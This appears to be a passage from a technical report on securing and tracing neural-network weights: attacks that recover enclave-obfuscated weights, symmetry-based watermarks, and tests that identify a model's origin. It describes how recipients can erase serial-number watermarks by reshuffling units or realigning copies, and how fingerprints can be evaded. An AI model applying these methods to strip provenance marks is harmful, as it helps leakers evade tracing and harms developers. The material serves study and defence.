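| TransLinkGuard | Reordering | 41.04 | 90.59 |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, rescaling, reordering | 40.97 | 90.33 |
| All four combined | All | 39.69 | 89.97 |

A surrogate built with full access was 91.11 per cent accurate, and one built with no access was 62.51 per cent accurate. For every design, even the one combining all four building blocks, the surrogate was at most 2.2 points less accurate than with full access. These are single runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point between designs mean little.

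Fine-tuning can repair many small errors, so high accuracy afterward doesn't prove that an attack recovered the exact weights. Zhou and colleagues therefore also checked the intermediate steps of Collapse on one BERT model. The attack put every column in its correct position and reconstructed the low-rank mask almost perfectly, so the accuracy did not come from fine-tuning alone.

Changing the key more often can help the attacker, since every change provides another view to compare. The first steps of Collapse also line up the views and remove the low-rank masks without using the base model. A developer of variants faces a similar problem if recipients share their copies.

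### A proposed countermeasure

Since the four building blocks never combine columns, Zhou and colleagues propose two new ones that do. The first makes each exposed column a mixture of two secret columns. The second also mixes the rows, and the enclave changes the input to compensate. Correcting the results takes about as long as with ArrowCloak. In the prototype, one BERT block took 903 milliseconds with the new scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak. Both designs are still slow compared with the graphics processor's calculations, which took only about 5 of those milliseconds with the new scheme and 6 with ArrowCloak.

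Against the new scheme, surrogates built with Collapse averaged 62.23 per cent, about the same as with no access, but individual results varied widely. On photographs, the surrogate was 15 points less accurate than one built with no access. This adds no protection, because an attacker could ignore the disguised weights. On film reviews, a small Qwen model's surrogate scored 66.94 per cent, compared with 51.17 for no access, so the disguised weights may still have leaked useful information.

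The researchers tested the scheme only against the original Collapse, which assumes that columns are not mixed. They don't claim that it is secure in general, and they leave adapted attacks to future work. An attacker who knew about the mixing could look for pairs of public columns that together explain each disguised one. A BERT matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs to check. Mixing the rows as well would make this harder, because the attacker would have to undo both changes together. Zhou and colleagues themselves suspect that an attacker could use a public base model to work out which columns GroupCover, an earlier design, had mixed.

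### Which of these defences an open-weight release could use

An open-weight model has to run without an enclave, so the file must contain everything needed to cancel the disguise. This rules out several techniques and limits the others to the model's symmetries.

| Technique | Possible in an open-weight release? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering feed-forward units | Yes, separately in each layer | The next matrix can absorb the new order |
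| Reordering the embedding dimension | Yes, but with one order for all layers | No enclave rearranges the vector between layers |
| Rescaling | Only where the activation function or normalisation allows it | Connected weights have to cancel the factors |
| Sparse and low-rank masks | No | The file would have to include the correction |
| Mixing columns | Only inside attention heads and across the embedding dimension | The activation function blocks it in feed-forward layers |
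| Changing the key regularly | No | Recipients can keep the file they already have |

A developer could still try to include a mask by publishing W + L with a small adapter that subtracts L. The model would work normally, but anyone could add the adapter to the published weights and get W.

An open-weight developer can therefore use mainly reordering and rescaling, which attackers undid even when an enclave held the key. Mixing inside attention heads is also possible, but it leaves the products of the paired matrices unchanged.

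An open-weight release also makes the attacker's task easier. The attacks on enclave designs had to match fine-tuned weights to a public model without the fine-tuning, whereas unaltered variants of one model differ only by symmetries.

A developer could instead release disguised weights that run only with an enclave. Recipients would then depend on the developer's key to use the model, so it would no longer be open-weight.

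## Observation: marking recipients and tracing the lineage of public models

A developer who cannot stop a tampered model from spreading may still want to know which recipient's copy it came from. Symmetries could help, because the arrangement of the weights can serve as a serial number. Researchers have also matched the weights of public models to trace which ones descend from which. This work gives some evidence of how matching performs on models that other people have fine-tuned, pruned or leaked.

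### A serial number made of symmetries

In the watermark that Fernandez and colleagues proposed in 2023, the developer makes two secret lists for every layer, one of 256 random orderings of the feed-forward units and one of 256 random orderings of the attention heads. Choosing one ordering from a list encodes one byte. The 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers and therefore 64 lists, so its orderings can hold a 64-byte identifier. Rotations of the query–key pairs can hold another 32 bytes, and rescaled normalisation gains can hold another 64.

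The developer needs the original weights to read the identifier. They apply each of the 256 listed orderings to an original layer and pick the one that brings it closest to the leaked layer. This is much easier than general weight matching, which has to consider every possible ordering. Comparing full matrices takes about 20 minutes, but comparing only 100 rows of each matrix takes seconds.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with times for the quick version. The last two columns show the percentage of bytes that the developer recovered after somebody added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 or reduced each weight to three bits. Results from the full comparison are in brackets where they differ.

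| Change that holds the identifier | Length (bytes) | Time to insert (s) | Time to read (s) | Recovered after noise (%) | Recovered at three bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 64 | 3.5 | 9.2 | 51.4 (99.6) | 72.0 (100) |
| Query–key rotation | 32 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rescaling | 64 | 2.7 | 31.7 | 100 | 98.1 (100) |
| All three | 160 | – | – | 60.8 (99.8) | 70.0 (99.4) |

Every byte survived when the researchers set half the weights to zero, and also when they fine-tuned the one model they tried this on. Even the worst result in the table, about 33 correct bytes out of 64, is enough to identify a recipient. Fernandez and colleagues calculate that eight bytes would match by chance about once in 100 million cases.

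### Erasing the serial number

None of those tests involved a recipient trying to remove the identifier by applying new symmetries. Fernandez and colleagues concede that if a recipient did this, the developer could still recognise the model as an unauthorised copy but could no longer tell who had leaked it.

Better analysis would not help the developer recover a layer's original order after the recipient has shuffled it at random. Suppose the layer reaches the recipient in the order P, and the recipient applies a random order Q before publishing it, so that the published order is QP. For any other recipient's order P′, exactly one order Q′ would have given the same result, and the recipient was as likely to pick Q′ as Q. The published order therefore contains no information about P. Cryptographers use the same principle in the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break without the key.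 Rescaling may hide the original factors slightly less completely, because it leaves rounding errors that might still contain a trace of them.

Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, confirmed by experiment that reordering destroys such information. They wanted to neutralise any malicious data hidden in a model's weights. Earlier shuffling methods had moved less than two-thirds of a language model's parameters. Wood and Stringer moved all of them by reordering the embedding dimension as well as the units inside each layer, and nobody could then extract the hidden data. This reduced the model's performance less than forms of quantization that users consider nearly lossless.

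A recipient who has a second recipient's copy could even match the two and move their own tampered model into the second copy's arrangement, so that the developer reads the second recipient's serial number. Fernandez and colleagues argue that combining several kinds of symmetry makes it hard for recipients who compare copies to work out what the developer did. But recipients don't need to know that, because they can match one copy to another without the original.

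Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, write that the identity information in the earlier scheme "can be easily erased". Their own watermark, developed at Lenovo, changes some of the numbers in the embedding vectors of selected tokens so that these vectors satisfy secret equations involving the products of query and key matrices. To check a suspect model, the developer first uses weight matching to undo any reordering, pairing the model's embedding dimensions with those of the original by cosine similarity, and then tests the equations.

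According to the paper, the mark survived fine-tuning, pruning, quantization, reordering, rescaling and comparison of different recipients' copies on three models of up to about 8 billion weights. But the scheme assumes that attackers never see the original weights. If an unmarked copy is public, a leaker can align it with the marked one and find every weight that differs. The marked copies are also no longer exact variants, because the changes to the embeddings are not symmetries. These changes are small and affect only a few vectors, so they would not stop a weight patch made for one recipient's copy from working on another's.

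*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025), a doctoral thesis, repeats the original scheme and its weakness without proposing a remedy. It also cites Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Serial numbers made of symmetries fail that standard, since a recipient can erase one without knowing the developer's lists.

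Once the recipient's mark is erased, recognizing a copy is less useful for an open-weight model than for a confidential one. If a company shared a confidential model with ten partners, finding a copy on a public website still proves that one of them broke the agreement. Finding a copy of an open-weight model doesn't prove this, because anyone may download and modify it, and the only thing worth knowing was who the recipient was.

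### Testing whether two models share an origin

Zhu and colleagues developed two tests of whether one public model derives from another. Both test the hypothesis that the models started from separate random weights. Models that did so count as independent even if they were trained on the same data, or if one was trained only on the other's answers.

The exact test pairs the feed-forward units of the two models by solving a linear assignment problem on the cosine similarity of their up weights. Fine-tuning doesn't move units, so if one model comes from the other, each unit usually pairs with the unit in the same position. If the models are independent, every pairing is equally likely, because training commutes with permutation. The test measures how close the pairing is to the original order and combines the results from all layers into a p-value, the probability that independent models would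 match at least this well.

Anyone can defeat the exact test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. The matching still pairs the units correctly, but the matched units are no longer in the same order, and the test only measures order.

The robust test avoids this by pairing the units twice:

1. It runs both models on the same text and records the gate value and the up value of every unit.
2. It pairs the units of the two models by their gate values.
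3. It pairs them again, using only their up values.
4. It measures how well the two pairings agree.

In related models, each unit has the same partner whether units are paired by gate values or by up values. Shuffling one model's units changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. In unrelated models, a unit's best partner by gate values is usually not its best partner by up values. With three units, the two pairings would match by chance one time in six, but with 11,008 units a chance match is practically impossible.

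The robust test assumes that a developer has to move a unit's gate and up weights together. Zhu and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no symmetry can separate them. The test's result is also not guaranteed to be a true p-value, but across 141 pairs of independent models, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

### Fine-tuned, leaked and pruned models

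Zhu and colleagues applied both tests to 21 public models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture, six of them trained from scratch. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related. For every related pair, both tests gave a value below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model descended from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train Llama 2.

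Comparing the models' outputs worked much less well. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, yet its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than did those of the original Llama and Amber, which started from separate random weights.

The researchers also tested whether similar training alone produces a match. They trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data with the same method, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data. At four points during the first 18 billion tokens of training, the robust test gave values from 0.03 to 0.81, which show no sign of a relationship.

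Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, was leaked to the public. The exact test showed that it was not independent of Llama 2, again with a p-value too small for the computer to represent. Two other models of the same size, Llama 3.1 and Palmyra-Fin, gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54. Miqu's result also shows that nobody had shuffled its feed-forward units before the leak, because the exact test works only if the units are in their original order.

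Pruning changes a model's shape, so only the robust test applies. Meta had said that it made the two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of the small models with every layer of the large one. All 28 layers of the 3-billion-parameter version had a counterpart, which showed that Meta had removed layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the original 32. The pairing also suggested which 8,192 of the 14,336 units in the first layer Meta had kept, and these came from all parts of the layer. In the 1-billion-parameter version, 13 of the 16 layers had a counterpart.

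In the hardest trial, the researchers tried to disguise Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, by replacing one feed-forward layer at a time. Each replacement started from random weights and learned to imitate the old layer's output on random inputs for 10,000 steps. The robust test still recognised all 32 replacements. The p-values ranged from 10⁻¹⁷⁴ to 10⁻⁶¹⁴ except at layer 31, where the replacement imitated the original much less accurately and the p-value was about 10⁻²⁶. A developer therefore could not hide the relationship between copies by retraining a single layer for each recipient.

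### Recognising a relative without recovering every unit

These tiny p-values are strong evidence of a shared origin, but they don't show that the tests paired every unit correctly. With 11,008 units in each of 32 layers, a rank correlation of about 0.07 in every layer would put the combined p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁸. Pairings that agreed on one unit in 14 and were otherwise random would give roughly that correlation. In the replaced Vicuna layers, the reported p-values correspond to correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5, where 1 means complete agreement.

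An attacker needs a much better match than that to convert a weight patch. For fine-tuned copies, the attack on ArrowCloak is better evidence, because it put nearly every column in its correct position.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to undo a rotation of the embedding dimension, and found this harder than recognising the model. They used least squares to find the rotation that best mapped one model's weights onto the other's. The method also found a matrix that aligned independent models, so they considered it unreliable.

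This objection is serious if the aim is to prove that two models are related, but it matters less to an attacker who already knows that they are. Its strength also depends on which matrix is compared. Unless the solution has to be a rotation, multiplying by a suitable matrix will turn almost any square matrix into any other, so a good fit is weak evidence that the models are related. An attacker would calculate the rotation from the embedding matrix, which has far more rows than columns, so the embedding matrices of unrelated models would not fit closely.

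### Fingerprints that symmetries leave unchanged

An investigator can compare quantities that stay the same under symmetries instead of matching units. HuRef, a method from 2024, compares products of weight matrices in which permutations and rotations cancel. Zhu and colleagues evaded it by rotating the embedding dimension of Llama 2 and replacing the normalisation gains, without changing the output. HuRef's three similarity scores between the original and the disguised copy were between 0.08 and 0.10, close to its scores for unrelated models, while the robust test still recognised the copy. HuRef's products leave out the gains, but they agree again if the investigator first multiplies the gains into the neighbouring matrices, as an attacker would before aligning two copies.

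In 2026, several groups published fingerprints designed to survive such changes. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the eigenvalues of WᵀW for each weight matrix W. Reordering or rotating W leaves these eigenvalues unchanged, and multiplying W by c multiplies them all by c². The fingerprint uses only the ratios between the larger eigenvalues, so c cancels. It reduces each matrix to one number and compares how these numbers change from layer to layer in two models.

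In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from brain imaging. They run two models on the same ten text samples, find groups of units that tend to be active together, and measure how closely the activity of the best-matching groups agrees. The table compares both fingerprints with the plain cosine similarity of the weights. On every measure, 1 means a perfect match.

| Compared with the original model | Cosine similarity of weights | Spectral signature | FNF |
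|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, units reordered | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.60–0.96 |
| Unrelated models | 0.01–0.27 | 0.60–0.92 | 0.17–0.38 |

Cosine similarity separates related from unrelated models very well, but fails completely once someone reorders the units. The new fingerprints survive reordering but leave a smaller gap between the two groups. The spectral signature gives the original Llama, which is unrelated to Llama 2, a score of 0.92, higher than the 0.89 for a copy of Llama 2 with 30 per cent of its weights pruned, so no single cut-off could classify both correctly. The signature works better for choosing the closest of several candidates. It assigned 126 of 128 public models to the right one of eight families and independently identified the same four missing layers in Llama 3.2.

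The FNF scores don't measure how far a model has moved from its origin. Llemma scored 0.83 against the chat version of Llama 2, while Vicuna scored only 0.60 after far less fine-tuning.

*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) tested another fingerprint based on products of matrices. The researchers shuffled the feed-forward units of fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The fingerprint's score changed by less than one part in 10 million, while cosine similarity lost more than 93 per cent of its signal in every case.

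Such fingerprints survive fine-tuning because weight matrices keep their overall structure. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) cites evidence that low-rank adapters and reinforcement learning mostly change weights in directions that mattered little in the original matrix.

A fingerprint that survives reordering may not survive other symmetries. The proof for the spectral signature covers rotations and a single scaling factor for the whole matrix. If a developer scaled each up unit by a different factor, or mixed the dimensions between value and output with a general invertible matrix, the eigenvalues of those matrices would change. Gate weights are safer because Llama's gated units don't allow them to be rescaled. After the gains have been multiplied in, only reorderings and rotations remain, and neither changes the eigenvalues. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting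 for Large Language Models* (2026) builds its fingerprint from the gate matrices alone.

According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), fingerprints based on weights are typically weak against merging and against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's answers. A tamperer could use distillation to hide a model's origin, but would have to pay for the training.

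### From public models to issued variants

Fingerprints can help attackers as well as investigators, because an attacker needs the right reference model to align a variant. If a company doesn't disclose which public model it started from, a fingerprint can narrow the candidates, and matching can then check each one. Keeping the origin secret therefore adds little separation as long as the base model is public.

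The exact test recognised all 69 related pairs of public models, which it could not have done if their owners had shuffled the units. These models still have their base model's arrangement of units, as identical copies would, so people can add one model's task vector to another without aligning them first.

These studies show that the relationship between models remains visible after heavy modification. None of them followed a weight patch or a tampering recipe from one recipient's variant to another's, and none includes a case in which a developer issued different arrangements of an open-weight model to hinder tampering. No one has observed how much such a release would slow people down, including those who have never heard of weight matching.
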